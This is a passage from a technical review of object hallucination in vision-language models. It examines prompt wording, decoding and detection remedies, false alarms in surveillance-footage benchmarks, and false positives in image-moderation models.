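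Only 200 of the 800 pictures concern missing objects, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. Several models almost never reported the missing object under any prompt, but they freely invented names and times. The headline rates therefore reflect errors in reading badges and clocks more than object hallucination. An automated check found that 22 of the 100 pictures in which a person's actions imply the object did not match their intended design, and the published rates include those 22.

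The prompts for missing objects also change more than tone. One instructs the model, "When uncertain, err on the side of PRESENT", and the harshest tells it to mark the object present unless it is completely certain the object is absent. These instructions change the rule for answering, much like lowering a detector's threshold, so a model will report more absent objects as present simply by following them.

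The middle level is more worrying because a conscientious operator might well write it. Its instructions are to scan the whole image carefully for any microphone, including small, blurred or partly hidden ones, and to decide based on visual evidence. In one example, the model correctly answered "absent" to the milder prompts and the harshest one, but answered "present" to the careful-scan prompt, on the grounds that the podium probably had a microphone built in. The stated confidence was 95 every time.

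### Long answers

Longer descriptions contain more invented objects partly because they mention more objects. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5 with different caption length limits. With a limit of 64 tokens, 21.3% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 46.9% at 128 tokens and 47.9% at 256. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented also roughly doubled, from 6.6% to 13.6%, so the number of mentions can't fully explain the increase.

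In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested whether large vision-language models (LVLMs) invent objects sooner when they have less to describe. This was an alternative to the usual explanation, that small errors build up as the text grows. They used 500 COCO photographs and three older models. Cropping each picture to the central third of its area made invented objects appear earlier in the reply. Putting two sentences about the picture into the prompt and asking for other details had the same effect, and adding more sentences made invented objects appear earlier still.

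Zheng and colleagues conclude that when the model runs out of things it can recognize but the prompt still requires a full description, it adds objects that would fit the scene. They measured where the invented objects appear in the reply, not how many there are, so the experiment doesn't prove that a sparse picture produces more of them. The finding is still a reason to avoid the prompt "describe the scene in detail" for an empty yard, where the model may run out of real objects after one sentence.

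Asking again in different words can miss invented objects because models often repeat them. In one study, models answered five prompts about each picture, and about 70% of the invented mentions were of an object that came up in at least two of the five replies.

### Where the explanations compete

Researchers attribute object hallucination to learned associations between objects, weak use of the picture, and compliance with the question. The experiments above show that none of these explains all the results on its own. In ORIC, false reports rise when the scene suggests the object, and compliance cannot explain this because the questions are neutral. Leading questions also produce false reports when the picture is random noise, which contains no scene and so cannot trigger associations between the objects in it.

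Weak use of the image is harder to establish as a cause. Seth and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave close to zero weight to image tokens while it wrote, and they suspect that this causes the errors. However, they averaged the weight over all the image tokens, and an average over hundreds of tokens is bound to be small. Zheng and colleagues found that the image's share of the model's attention was higher for a real object than for an invented one between 45% and 64% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 50%.

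Where the attention goes appears to matter more than how much of it there is. Song and colleagues used separate software to divide each picture into a set *C* of regions by type, such as sofa, dog or floor. For each object word, they added up the share of attention *p*(*c*) that fell on each type and calculated a normalized entropy:

$$\mathrm{SAE} = -\frac{1}{\log |C|}\sum_{c \in C} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

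The result is 0 when all the attention falls on one type of region and 1 when it is spread evenly. It tended to be low for real objects and high for invented ones, most clearly in the model's middle layers. A score combining this result with the total attention on the picture ranked real objects above invented ones 77% of the time.

This suggests that the model uses the picture when it invents an object, but without focusing on anything in particular. Position in the text may explain part of the pattern, as Zohrabi and colleagues found for total attention.

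### Changing how the model picks its words

If habit outweighs the picture, one remedy is to measure the habit and subtract it. In visual contrastive decoding, the model processes the picture *v* and a distorted copy *v′*, for instance one with added noise. Software then combines the two scores ℓ for each possible next token *y*:

$$\text{new score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid v) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid v')$$

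Tokens that score well even without a clear picture lose ground. That is the theory, at least.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that it fails on yes/no questions. With the distorted pictures, LLaVA-1.5 did not hallucinate more but mostly answered "no", and subtracting those answers pushed the final result towards "yes". They published accuracy *A* and the share of "yes" answers *Y*, and on a balanced test these are enough to recover both error rates:

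$$\text{false-positive rate} = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = Y + A - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On POPE's random questions, contrastive decoding raised the false-positive rate from 2.1% to 7.8% and cut missed objects from 23.7% to 15.0%. On adversarial questions about GQA, another photo collection, false positives rose from 23.1% to 35.3% and misses fell from 15.1% to 8.7%. The method behaves like a lower threshold for answering "yes". Accuracy on the random questions rose from 87.1% to 88.6%, so the method could appear to reduce hallucination even though false positives nearly quadrupled. Yin and colleagues got comparable gains by instructing the model to answer "yes" if possible.

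Much of the apparent benefit of contrastive methods in other studies comes from a step that discards improbable tokens. Models often pick each token at random, weighted by its probability. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% when asked about an absent cell phone, so random picking would produce a false report about once in eleven tries. Discarding improbable tokens accounts for nearly all of the contrastive methods' advantage over random picking. An operator can get this benefit without a contrastive method by setting the model to always output its most probable answer.

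Results on captions are no better. Song and colleagues found that 55.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object with visual contrastive decoding, compared with 47.9% when the model took the most probable token each time. Zheng and colleagues tried three earlier contrastive methods on the newer Qwen2-VL, and all three increased the share of descriptions with an invented object, from 50% to between 53% and 75%.

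### Finding invented objects and removing them

Other remedies first try to identify the words most likely to be wrong. HalTrapper, which Zheng and colleagues built on their findings, adds "There is also" to a finished caption, which forces the model to name one more object when it has probably run out of real ones. The method then flags objects in the caption whose attention patterns resemble that of the extra object. It also prompts the model to name objects that might lie outside the frame and flags those too. When the model writes the final caption, HalTrapper lowers the probability of every flagged object.

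HaloProbe uses two small classifiers. One estimates from the model's internal signals the probability *f* that an object is real, after training on data balanced so that position and repetition give nothing away. The other estimates the same probability, *g*, from position and repetition alone. The combined estimate is

$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{f\,g}{f\,g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If the internal signals give 0.7, but the word comes late in the caption and *g* is only 0.4, the estimate is about 0.61. A separate language model, GPT-5, then removes the flagged objects from the caption.

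Song and colleagues instead intervene while the model writes, pulling scattered attention towards the parts of the picture on which the model's components agree.

| Remedy | Model | Captions with an invented object | Effect on real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalTrapper | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.2% → 41.6% | Recall 80.3% → 80.1% |
| Attention entropy | LLaVA-1.5 | 47.9% → 24.2% | Recall 78.1% → 68.2% |
| Limit of 64 tokens instead of 256 | LLaVA-1.5 | 47.9% → 21.3% | F1 77.0% → 74.5% |
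| HaloProbe with editing | Qwen3-VL | 24.8% → 12.2% | F1 74.6%, unchanged |
| HaloProbe with editing | InternVL3.5 | 31.6% → 16.6% | F1 74.5% → 75.7% |

Limiting caption length removed as many mentions of absent objects as the attention method did. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, and users who only want alerts have little need for long captions.

The strength of the attention method is also hard to set. At 0.4, 40.2% of captions still mentioned an absent object, and recall was 75.1%. At 0.6, only 2.6% did, but recall fell to 37.8%, and at 0.7 it was 8.9%. The 0.7 setting looks best if judged only on hallucination. A value that works on COCO photographs might leave a model reporting almost nothing on night footage, and nobody would notice from the alerts.

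HaloProbe has the best figures in the table, but its detector is weaker than its 90% accuracy suggests. About 84% of the objects in the test captions were real, so a detector that called every object real would have been nearly as accurate. The published precision and recall imply that the detector caught about 60% of the invented objects and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones. For Qwen3-VL, F1 stayed the same while inventions fell, which means that the editing also removed some real objects. Zohrabi and colleagues trained the detector on labelled COCO captions. A site would probably need labels for its own footage and access to internal signals that closed commercial models generally don't expose.

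Most of this evidence comes from captions, but Song and colleagues also tested their method on a four-legged robot that used LLaVA-1.5 to choose where to walk. This test is closer to a robot's work on an inspection round than any score on photographs. Over 120 runs with a single target, the number of proposed targets that the robot could not find fell from 0.92 to 0.25 per run, and the success rate rose from 67% to 92%.

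### Training, and room for "unclear"

Developers can also train a model to hallucinate less. Seth and colleagues tested two such methods, both built on LLaVA-1.5: LLaVA-RLHF, which learns from people's preferences between answers, and LURE, which trains a model to revise descriptions that contain invented details. Neither helped much with leading questions. LLaVA-RLHF scored within two points of the original model on all three tasks. LURE gained eight points on the removal questions but lost 13 on the location questions.

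Training on one site's false alarms is a narrower task, and it might work better at that site because errors cluster around particular views, at least until someone moves the camera. It could also just teach the model to answer "no" more often, so the operator would need to retest the model on frames that contain the object.

Step-by-step reasoning did not help. When Seth and colleagues asked four models to reason before answering, accuracy fell on every task for every model, by up to 3.4 points. Li, Ling and colleagues found no consistent benefit on ORIC either.

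Seth and colleagues added an instruction to their leading questions, telling the model to respond with "no" if the object was not in the image. This changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, sometimes for the worse. Adding "or answer 'unclear'" to a leading question may well do just as little, although they did not test it.

Asking a separate question about visibility first looks more promising. In *Tone Matters*, a model answered "No" when asked whether the time on a watch was clearly visible, but gave 3:13 when asked to transcribe the time on the same watch. Software that asks about visibility first, and stops at "no", would never have received the invented time. However, if the model overlooks an object at the first question, it never goes on to describe it. If "unclear" is a permitted answer, someone also has to look at those frames, and an operator who treats "unclear" as "no" to save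 staff time will miss more objects.

### Rewriting a prompt for a camera

Suppose an alert system sends each suspicious frame to a model with the prompt "Describe the weapon the man is carrying." The prompt assumes that there is a man and that he is carrying a weapon. If he is holding an umbrella, a model that follows the prompt may still describe a weapon, and details such as its color and length would make the report more convincing.

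Two questions can replace the prompt without presupposing any of this:

1. "Is there a person in this image? Answer yes, no or unclear."
2. "What, if anything, is the person holding? If you cannot tell, answer 'unclear'."

The software asks about the person's hands only after a "yes", and does so in a new request so the model has no earlier text to stay consistent with. It limits the reply to a few words. If the model reports a weapon or answers "unclear" to either question, a guard gets the frame as well as the model's description.

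A model given the neutral wording will probably miss some weapons, because it has to name the object unaided. It may get the name wrong, as GPT-4V did with the whisk, or describe a pistol only as "a dark object". If the reply is vague, the operator could ask "Is the object a phone, a tool, a weapon, something else or unclear?", which mentions a weapon without assuming there is one.

Misses also add up over the two steps. In a hypothetical system where the model finds 95% of the people and then correctly names 80% of the weapons they hold, the system reports 76% of the armed people, not counting any sent to the guard because the model answered "unclear". ORIC's results suggest that the real percentages could be lower, since a weapon is out of place almost everywhere.

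## Tests on surveillance footage

Most published tests of vision-language models on security footage cover events, such as fights and burglaries, rather than objects. A model can falsely report an event without hallucinating an object, for example by mistaking a hug for a fight. The rates below therefore include several kinds of false alarm, and the share caused by hallucinated objects is unknown.

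### False alarms and missed events

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters on 950 real surveillance videos from the UCF-Crime collection. The videos covered 13 categories, including burglary, arson, shooting and road accidents. The software took one frame per second and asked each model whether the frame showed the event named in the video's label. Each question had three wordings, which ranged from asking "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" to asking whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that the frame showed fighting-like behavior or its consequences. Only a "yes" counted as an alert.

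UCF-Crime labels whole videos, so a video labeled "burglary" may mostly show an empty hallway. Cavasin and colleagues therefore reviewed 65 of the videos by hand. Of the 5,909 frames, 2,342 recognizably showed the event and 3,567 did not. The last column of the table is calculated from these counts and the two published rates.

| Model | False-positive rate | Recall | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
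| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.4% | 25.4% | 72% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.8% | 40.7% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 55.0% | 78.3% | 48% |
| InstructBLIP | 82.0% | 94.7% | 43% |

About 40% of the frames showed the event, so a program that flagged every frame would have been right about 40% of the time. InstructBLIP's alerts were right only slightly more often than that. Qwen2.5-VL's alerts were usually right, but it missed three of every four frames that showed the event.

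One flagged frame may be enough to make a guard look, so a model can miss some frames of a burglary and still catch it. Across all 950 videos and three wordings, Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame 67% of the time, and InstructBLIP 99%. These figures overstate how well both models did, because a wrong "yes" anywhere in the video also counts. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL flagged nothing in 77% of its passes through the shooting videos. Some of the shots may have been fired off camera or between two sampled frames.

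Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, found that Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was even more cautious. They cut the test videos of two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one, two or three seconds and asked the model whether each clip showed anomalous human behavior. A clip counted as anomalous if any of its frames did. They tried 13 prompts, one of their own and 12 that chatbots had written at different lengths.

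On ShanghaiTech, the model's precision, the share of its alerts that were right, was between 82% and 100%, but its recall was between 0.7% and 18%. Yao and colleagues then added to each prompt a sentence listing the types of event in the dataset, such as fighting. They summarize the effect with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two.

With one medium-length prompt and three-second clips, every alert was correct, but the model found only 4.5% of the anomalous clips, so F1 was 0.09. With the list, recall rose to 53.3% and precision fell to 81.2%. This gave an F1 of 0.64, the best result in the study.

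The paper's abstract presents this as a rise in the peak score from 0.09 to 0.64, which overstates the gain. The prompt that scored 0.64 with a list scored 0.09 without one, but another prompt reached 0.29 without a list, with 82.4% precision and 17.8% recall. The best prompt with a list found three times as many anomalous clips as that one at about the same precision, so the list probably did more than make the model more likely to answer "yes". Without a list, the model has to guess what the operator considers abnormal. Yao and colleagues give the example of running, which is normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area.

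The higher recall came with more false positives, but the false-positive rate is hard to state because it depends on how many clips were ordinary. If half were, the rate for the best prompt would be about 12%, and it would be lower if anomalies were rarer. On CHAD, which has sharper pictures, the best F1 was only 0.48, and the model still missed two-thirds of the anomalous clips.

### Footage in which nothing happens

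The false-positive rates in the first table come from crime videos, where the harmless frames show the minutes around a robbery or an assault. Most cameras don't film such events. Cavasin and colleagues also tested the models on 50 normal videos, asking about all 13 categories in all three wordings, or 1,950 combinations per model.

| Model | Harmless frames flagged in crime videos | Frames flagged in normal videos | Combinations with at least one false alert |
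|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.4% | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.8% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 55.0% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 82.0% | 41.9% | 62.1% |

Every model did better on the normal videos, but by very different factors. InstructBLIP's rate halved, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell about ninetyfold.

The questions explain part of the difference. The software checked each crime video only for the crime that took place there, so the question fitted the scene, such as shoplifting in a shop or a collision on a road. In normal videos, most of the 13 questions had little to do with the scene. The drop fits the results of the ORIC test described earlier, in which models reported more absent objects when the scene suggested them. Frames from crime videos are also harder to label, and a second annotator might have agreed with the model on some of the "false" alerts.

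The 0.07% figure is the most encouraging in this literature for a quiet site with a cautious model, but it comes from only 50 videos and applies to one question at a time. Qwen2.5-VL raised a false alert in about 30 of the 1,950 combinations. If each alert fell in a different video, an operator who asked all 13 questions in one wording might have had a false alert in as many as a fifth of the normal videos.

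### An index that only counts "yes"

Few operators have time to label thousands of frames, so Cavasin and colleagues also propose a "hallucination index" that needs no labels. For each combination of video and wording, software calculates the share of frames that the model flagged and assigns a weight: −0.5 if the share is below 10%, 0 from 10% to 40%, 0.5 from 40% to 70%, 1 from 70% to 95%, and 1.5 from 95% up. The index is the average weight,

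$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k B_k$$

where *B<sub>k</sub>* is the number of combinations in band *k*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of that band and *N* is the total. InstructBLIP scored 1.20, because it flagged nearly every frame in 71% of the combinations. DeepSeek-VL scored 0.71, LLaVA-1.5 0.06 and Qwen2.5-VL −0.16.

Cavasin and colleagues call the index a proxy, but it is a loose one because it doesn't account for whether a "yes" was correct. If a building burns from the first frame to the last, a model that correctly reports the fire throughout gets the worst weight. A model that never answers "yes" gets the best possible score, and so does one that wrongly flags one frame in every twenty.

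The evidence offered for the index is that it ranks the four models in the same order as the hand-labeled false-positive rates do. But the share of frames flagged also gives that order, and so does recall. The model with the worst index also found the most crimes. The index measures how readily a model answers "yes", which is useful for spotting a model as extreme as InstructBLIP, but it cannot separate hallucination from sensitivity.

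The same paper's claim that Qwen2.5-VL cuts review time by more than 85% is based on comparing the computer's processing time with the length of the videos. It leaves out the time a person spends looking at flagged frames. InstructBLIP saves the most time by this measure, 91%, but it flags 83% of all frames, so a reviewer would still have to watch most of the footage.

### Prompts and examples

Wording changes how often models report absent objects in photographs, and it has at least as much effect on footage. In one of the three VESSI wordings, the question was whether the frame showed something "that could be interpreted as" the crime. With this wording, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames. Its false-positive rate was 13.7% and its recall 17.0%, so its alerts were hardly better than random. Across the other two wordings, its false-positive rate averaged about 20% and its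 recall about 53%. The "uncertain" answers removed some false alarms but also most of the model's ability to detect crimes.

*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, compared three prompts on UCF-Crime. With the first, the model had to describe the clip briefly. With the second, it had to choose from a list of the 13 categories plus "Normal". The third added four labeled example pictures. In each case, a separate language program picked the category that followed most clearly from the model's text. The table shows how often it picked a category other than "Normal" for segments of normal video.

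| Model | Describe the clip | Choose from a list | List and four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 11.3% | 21.7% | 68.7% |
| NVILA-8B | 6.7% | 5.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 80.7% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

Benschop and colleagues conclude that examples tend to increase false positives. The average rate did rise, but Gemma accounts for most of the increase, and the rate fell for two of the four models. The examples showed a shooting, a car crash, a fight and a theft, but no ordinary scene, which may have taught Gemma that the answer is always an incident. Adding an example of an ordinary scene would be easy to try.

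VideoLLaMA3's 80.7% may not be due to errors by the model. With the open prompt, the model wrote a free description, and the other program matched it to a crime or to "Normal". That program could have classified a correct description of a man walking through a door as a burglary. When a system passes a caption to a second program for classification, either program can cause a false alarm, and this test doesn't show which one failed.

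All four models labeled more videos correctly with the list of categories, but only 27% to 35% of them. With the examples, NVILA labeled 45% correctly, the highest share in the comparison.

### Blurred faces

An operator may want to hide people's identities before footage reaches a model or the company that runs it. Benschop and colleagues tested how this affects false alarms on RWF-2000, a set of short real-world clips showing either a fight or normal activity. They blurred the faces, replaced them with artificial ones, or replaced whole bodies.

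The published results are accuracy *A*, averaged over the two kinds of clip, and the false-positive rate. If the system makes one decision per clip, recall is 2*A* − 1 plus the false-positive rate. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the recall calculated this way.

| Model | No filter | Faces blurred | Bodies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 20.5% / 93.0% | 31.0% / 93.5% | 27.5% / 92.0% |
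| NVILA-8B | 14.0% / 79.0% | 16.0% / 77.5% | 21.5% / 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.5% / 89.0% | 33.5% / 88.5% | 35.5% / 87.0% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 8.5% / 75.0% | 10.5% / 72.0% | 2.0% / 51.0% |

Blurring raised every model's false-positive rate by 2 to 10.5 percentage points but barely changed recall. The two-point increases amount to a few clips, and Benschop and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the evidence is much stronger for Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL than for the other two models. On UCF-Crime, a privacy filter also raised the false-positive rate of all four models, by 4 to 14 points.

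Replacing whole bodies was worse for accuracy. The software drew the same person slightly differently from one frame to the next, which made the movement look inconsistent. With this filter, VideoLLaMA3's false alarms nearly disappeared, but the model missed about half of the fights. Someone who looked only at the alerts would have mistaken this for an improvement.

Nobody has a good explanation yet for the effect of plain blurring, but a false-positive rate measured on clear footage doesn't apply to a site that blurs faces.

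### Objects that suggest trouble

Objects that really are in a scene may cause some false event reports. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, compared the decisions of vision-language models on surveillance-style tasks with the models' training material. In that material, certain objects often appear with phrases about normal or abnormal situations. The models relied on these pairings and made mistakes when a familiar object appeared in a scene where the usual association didn't apply.

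Suppose that knives appear in training mostly beside words about attacks. A model shown a cook cutting bread may then identify the knife correctly but wrongly report a threat. Conversely, an object that usually accompanies harmless text could make a model overlook a real incident. Si and colleagues described a similar mechanism for objects, in which a toilet led a model to report a sink.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, VAD-DPO, trains the model on pairs of clips that look alike but differ in meaning, so that the object alone no longer determines the answer. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. They report improvements on six datasets, with the largest gains where the right answer depends on the scene. A site could use the same idea for testing by pairing each alarming clip with a harmless one that contains the same objects.

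### Why the rates disagree

Qwen2.5-VL is the most cautious of the four models in VESSI and has the highest false-positive rate of the four on the Delft fight clips. Both studies used the same 7-billion-parameter version.

| Test of Qwen2.5-VL | What counts as harmless | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VESSI, normal videos | A frame of normal video, one crime per question | 0.07% |
| VESSI, crime videos | A frame of a crime video that does not show the crime | 6.4% |
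| Delft, UCF-Crime, with a list | A stretch of normal video, any of 13 labels | 10.7% |
| Delft, fight clips | A normal clip, "Fighting" or "Normal" | 24.5% |
| Delft, fight clips, faces blurred | The same | 33.5% |

The number of labels explains only a little of this spread. Adding the rates for all 13 questions in VESSI's normal videos would give at most about 1% of frames, still far below 10.7%. But the Delft system judged stretches of up to 256 frames at once, and a longer stretch contains more moments that could set off an alarm.

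The answer format also matters. On the fight clips, the model had to choose between "Fighting", defined to include pushing, and "Normal", defined as peaceful activity with no signs of aggression or conflict. A clip of people jostling at a counter fits neither definition well, whereas a VESSI question about the same scene could be answered "no".

Clip length also affects misses. A single frame can show a gun or a fire, but not whether a man picking up a bag is stealing it. With their best prompt on ShanghaiTech, Yao and colleagues found that recall rose from 36% to 53% when clips grew from one second to three. On CHAD, longer clips brought no consistent gain. The choice of footage alone can also change how well a model appears to perform. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) reports that models without extra training did worse on RWF-2000 than on another collection of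 violent videos.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) reports 65% accuracy on UCF-Crime for the best untrained model, and many of its mistakes confuse one property crime with another, such as shoplifting with stealing. These mistakes lower the accuracy score but don't cause false alarms, because a guard would respond to either crime.

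Given these differences, the Charlotte results of Yao and colleagues don't really contradict VESSI. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without a list and Qwen2.5-VL on single frames both miss most events and raise few false alarms, while InstructBLIP misses few events and raises many false alarms. Most of the prompts and filters in these studies reduced one type of error but increased the other. A false-positive rate is therefore nearly useless to a buyer without the recall from the same test.

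### Newer models

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP date from 2023, and Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from 2025. Their rates are not estimates for current models. Current models may do much better on the same footage, or they may just fall at a different point on the trade-off, since the older models also varied in this way.

Small models remain relevant for on-camera processing, but Gemma 3 is the only tested model within the size limit Gigot gives for such processing. The VESSI models each used about 17 gigabytes of memory on a desktop graphics card.

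Clemson University describes VANTAGE-Bench, a new public benchmark and leaderboard for footage from fixed cameras. Its designers criticize older tests for relying on web videos and multiple-choice questions, which show the model the right answer among the options. A leaderboard could keep up with new models better than single papers do, provided it reports false alarms on uneventful footage separately.

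### Questions about weapons

Published tests of weapon detection, where a false alarm can bring armed police, are mostly of object detectors. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% for a weapon detector on 2,191 images, only 444 of which had no weapon. If each of the other images contained one weapon, the detector made about 95 false detections. Anywhere from none to all of these could have been in the weapon-free images, so the false-positive rate on those images could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. The precision is high mainly because four in five of the test images contained a weapon.

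Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, built a system in which a detector looks for guns, knives and blunt objects such as iron rods, and a vision-language model then examines about five seconds of video around each detection. A quick first check is meant to discard harmless cases, and a second one writes a report with a threat level. They measured only the detector, which had a precision of 85.7% and a recall of 75.7%. They did not test whether the vision-language model removes the detector's false alarms or confirms them.

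The closest thing to a test of weapon detection by vision-language models is a benchmark, described by Princeton Engineering, of 185 hours of public footage from police departments in three US states and the District of Columbia. Students marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. Of 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best got about 77% of the one-minute videos right, and the worst 11%. These figures combine all the actions, so they don't show how often a model reported a drawn weapon that wasn't there.

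Ambient.ai has described such an error in its own security platform, which runs on a vision-language model, according to the company's guide *Best Gun Detection Systems for Physical Security in 2026*. In *Why Our Platform Flagged a Toy Blaster*, Ashok (2026) recounts how the platform raised a high-severity firearm alert over a group of children in costume who were carrying toy blasters. A person reviewed the alert and gave the all-clear. Ashok, who works in marketing at the company, presents this as proof that combining software with human review works. This single incident doesn't show how many toys, tools and phones the platform flags for each real gun.

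## Tests on content moderation and inspection images

A camera system that reports a child's toy blaster as a firearm has hallucinated an object. A content-moderation model that correctly identifies the toy but still blocks the photograph under a rule against weapons has misapplied the rule. In moderation, both errors block a harmless photograph, and most tests count them together. Only the first is object hallucination, so the false-positive rates for moderation are upper limits on how often it happens.

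### From a written policy to a verdict

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that much later work builds on. The operator writes a policy with categories such as nudity, weapons and self-harm, and lists under each one what an image may and may not show. The model receives the policy and the image, and returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the best-fitting category and a written reason. The operator can change the policy without retraining the model, for instance by moving a line from the prohibited list to the permitted list to allow nudity in medical teaching.

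The published scores imply that "safe" was the correct answer for 464 of the 824 test cases. The larger LlavaGuard model wrongly flagged 9.7% of these and found 91% of the unsafe cases. GPT-4o flagged about 10% of the safe cases but found only 56% of the unsafe ones. ImageGuard, another moderation model, flagged 41% of the safe cases. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged no safe cases but passed more than 99% of the unsafe ones. *SingGuard* (2026) gives the same Meta model an F1 score of 0.0025 out of 1 on pictures of weapons.

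Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025), in *ShieldGemma 2*, used a simpler format. The prompt contains one rule and asks whether the image violates it, yes or no. Software then turns the log-likelihoods ℓ of the two words into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}/T}+\alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}/T}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}/T}+2\alpha}$$

With *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.3 gets a score of 0.67. Larger values of *T* or *α* move the score closer to 0.5. The operator can set a threshold on this score, as with object detectors, which most vision-language systems don't allow.

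The team relabeled images from UnsafeBench, a public collection, under Google's rules and then compared several models on them. The table shows the share of harmless images that each model flagged.

| Model | Flagged as dangerous | Flagged as violent |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4B), without moderation training | 6.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7% | 37.5% |
| LlavaGuard 7B, with Google's rules | 31.4% | 59.9% |
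| LlavaGuard 7B, with its own rules | 72.7% | 87.0% |

ShieldGemma 2 found all the dangerous images, while Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini found 80%. Google had an advantage because it wrote the rules, relabeled the images and trained its model on the same rules. Many of the harmless images were also borderline cases originally labeled unsafe, so the models would probably flag ordinary photographs less often.

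The last two rows are for the same model and the same images, but the false-positive rate for violence rose by 27 points when the rules changed. Hallucinated objects can hardly explain that, so most of the increase must come from images that LlavaGuard's rules forbid and Google's allow.

### Wrong about the picture or wrong about the rule

Keeping the image and changing the rule is a good way to separate the two errors, and Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a benchmark on it. They first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. Code then applied the rules to those facts. If *A<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) stands for the facts about image *x* in category *c*, and *f<sub>c,p</sub>* for the rule that policy *p* sets for that category, the correct answer is

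$$\text{block}(x) = \bigvee_{c} f_{c,p}\bigl(A_c(x)\bigr)$$

so one broken rule is enough to block the image. A medical photograph of a naked body passes under a policy for medical education and fails under one for family viewing.

The test has 2,000 questions about 265 images. In the main score, a pair of questions about one image counts as correct only if the model blocks the image under the stricter rule and passes it under the looser one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. A small model that the researchers trained for the task scored 72.1.

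The published accuracy and F1 scores also give a rough estimate of false positives, if we assume that half the correct answers are "block". Under one set of policies, Gemini and Claude wrongly blocked about a fifth of the permitted images and GPT-5.4 about an eighth. Under a second set, all three wrongly blocked roughly 5% to 10%. GPT-5.4 and Claude also missed more of the images they should have blocked than under the first set, while Gemini missed about the same share.

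Three vision-language models recorded the facts in the benchmark's answer key by majority vote, and they agreed unanimously on 97.5% of some 475,000 entries. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because models share blind spots, as they did in the test with missing handlebars and spouts. If all three hallucinate a weapon, the key will wrongly list one. People who answered the benchmark's questions without seeing the key agreed with it 88% to 90% of the time.

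Helff and colleagues included similar cases, which they call policy exceptions. In these, the image breaks the default policy but the model receives a policy that permits it. Judging from its published scores, ImageGuard got only about 17% of the exceptions right, compared with 89% for LlavaGuard. Much of ImageGuard's 41% false-positive rate therefore probably comes from ignoring the policy.

Piao, Yan and colleagues come closer to testing lookalikes in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). They used an image editor to turn unsafe pictures into harmless ones that differ in only one spot, for instance by replacing a weapon with a camera. One of their five policies permits everything, so every flag under it is a false positive. Under that policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 53% of the images, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 55% and QwenGuard-7B, a moderation model, flagged 84%.

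Half of those images are the unedited originals, and flagging them is a policy error. But even if QwenGuard-7B flagged every original, it must have flagged at least two-thirds of the edited pictures to reach 84%. Some of these flags may come from hallucinated weapons, and others from a tendency to answer "unsafe" whatever the picture shows. QwenGuard also blocked an image of a revolver in a museum display under a policy that explicitly allows historical exhibits, and its written reason correctly identified the handgun.

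If a moderation model's written reason is accurate, it can help an auditor tell what kind of error the model made. When Helff and colleagues asked people to check LlavaGuard's output, the reviewers agreed with 88% of the ratings but only 81% of the reasons. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) tested eight moderation methods that write reasons and found substantial hallucination, which it divides into errors about the image and errors in attributing the safety problem. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) instead labels the rules an image triggers separately from the final decision, so a test can show whether a model chose the wrong rule or reached the wrong verdict from the right one.

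### Harmless posts that resemble harmful ones

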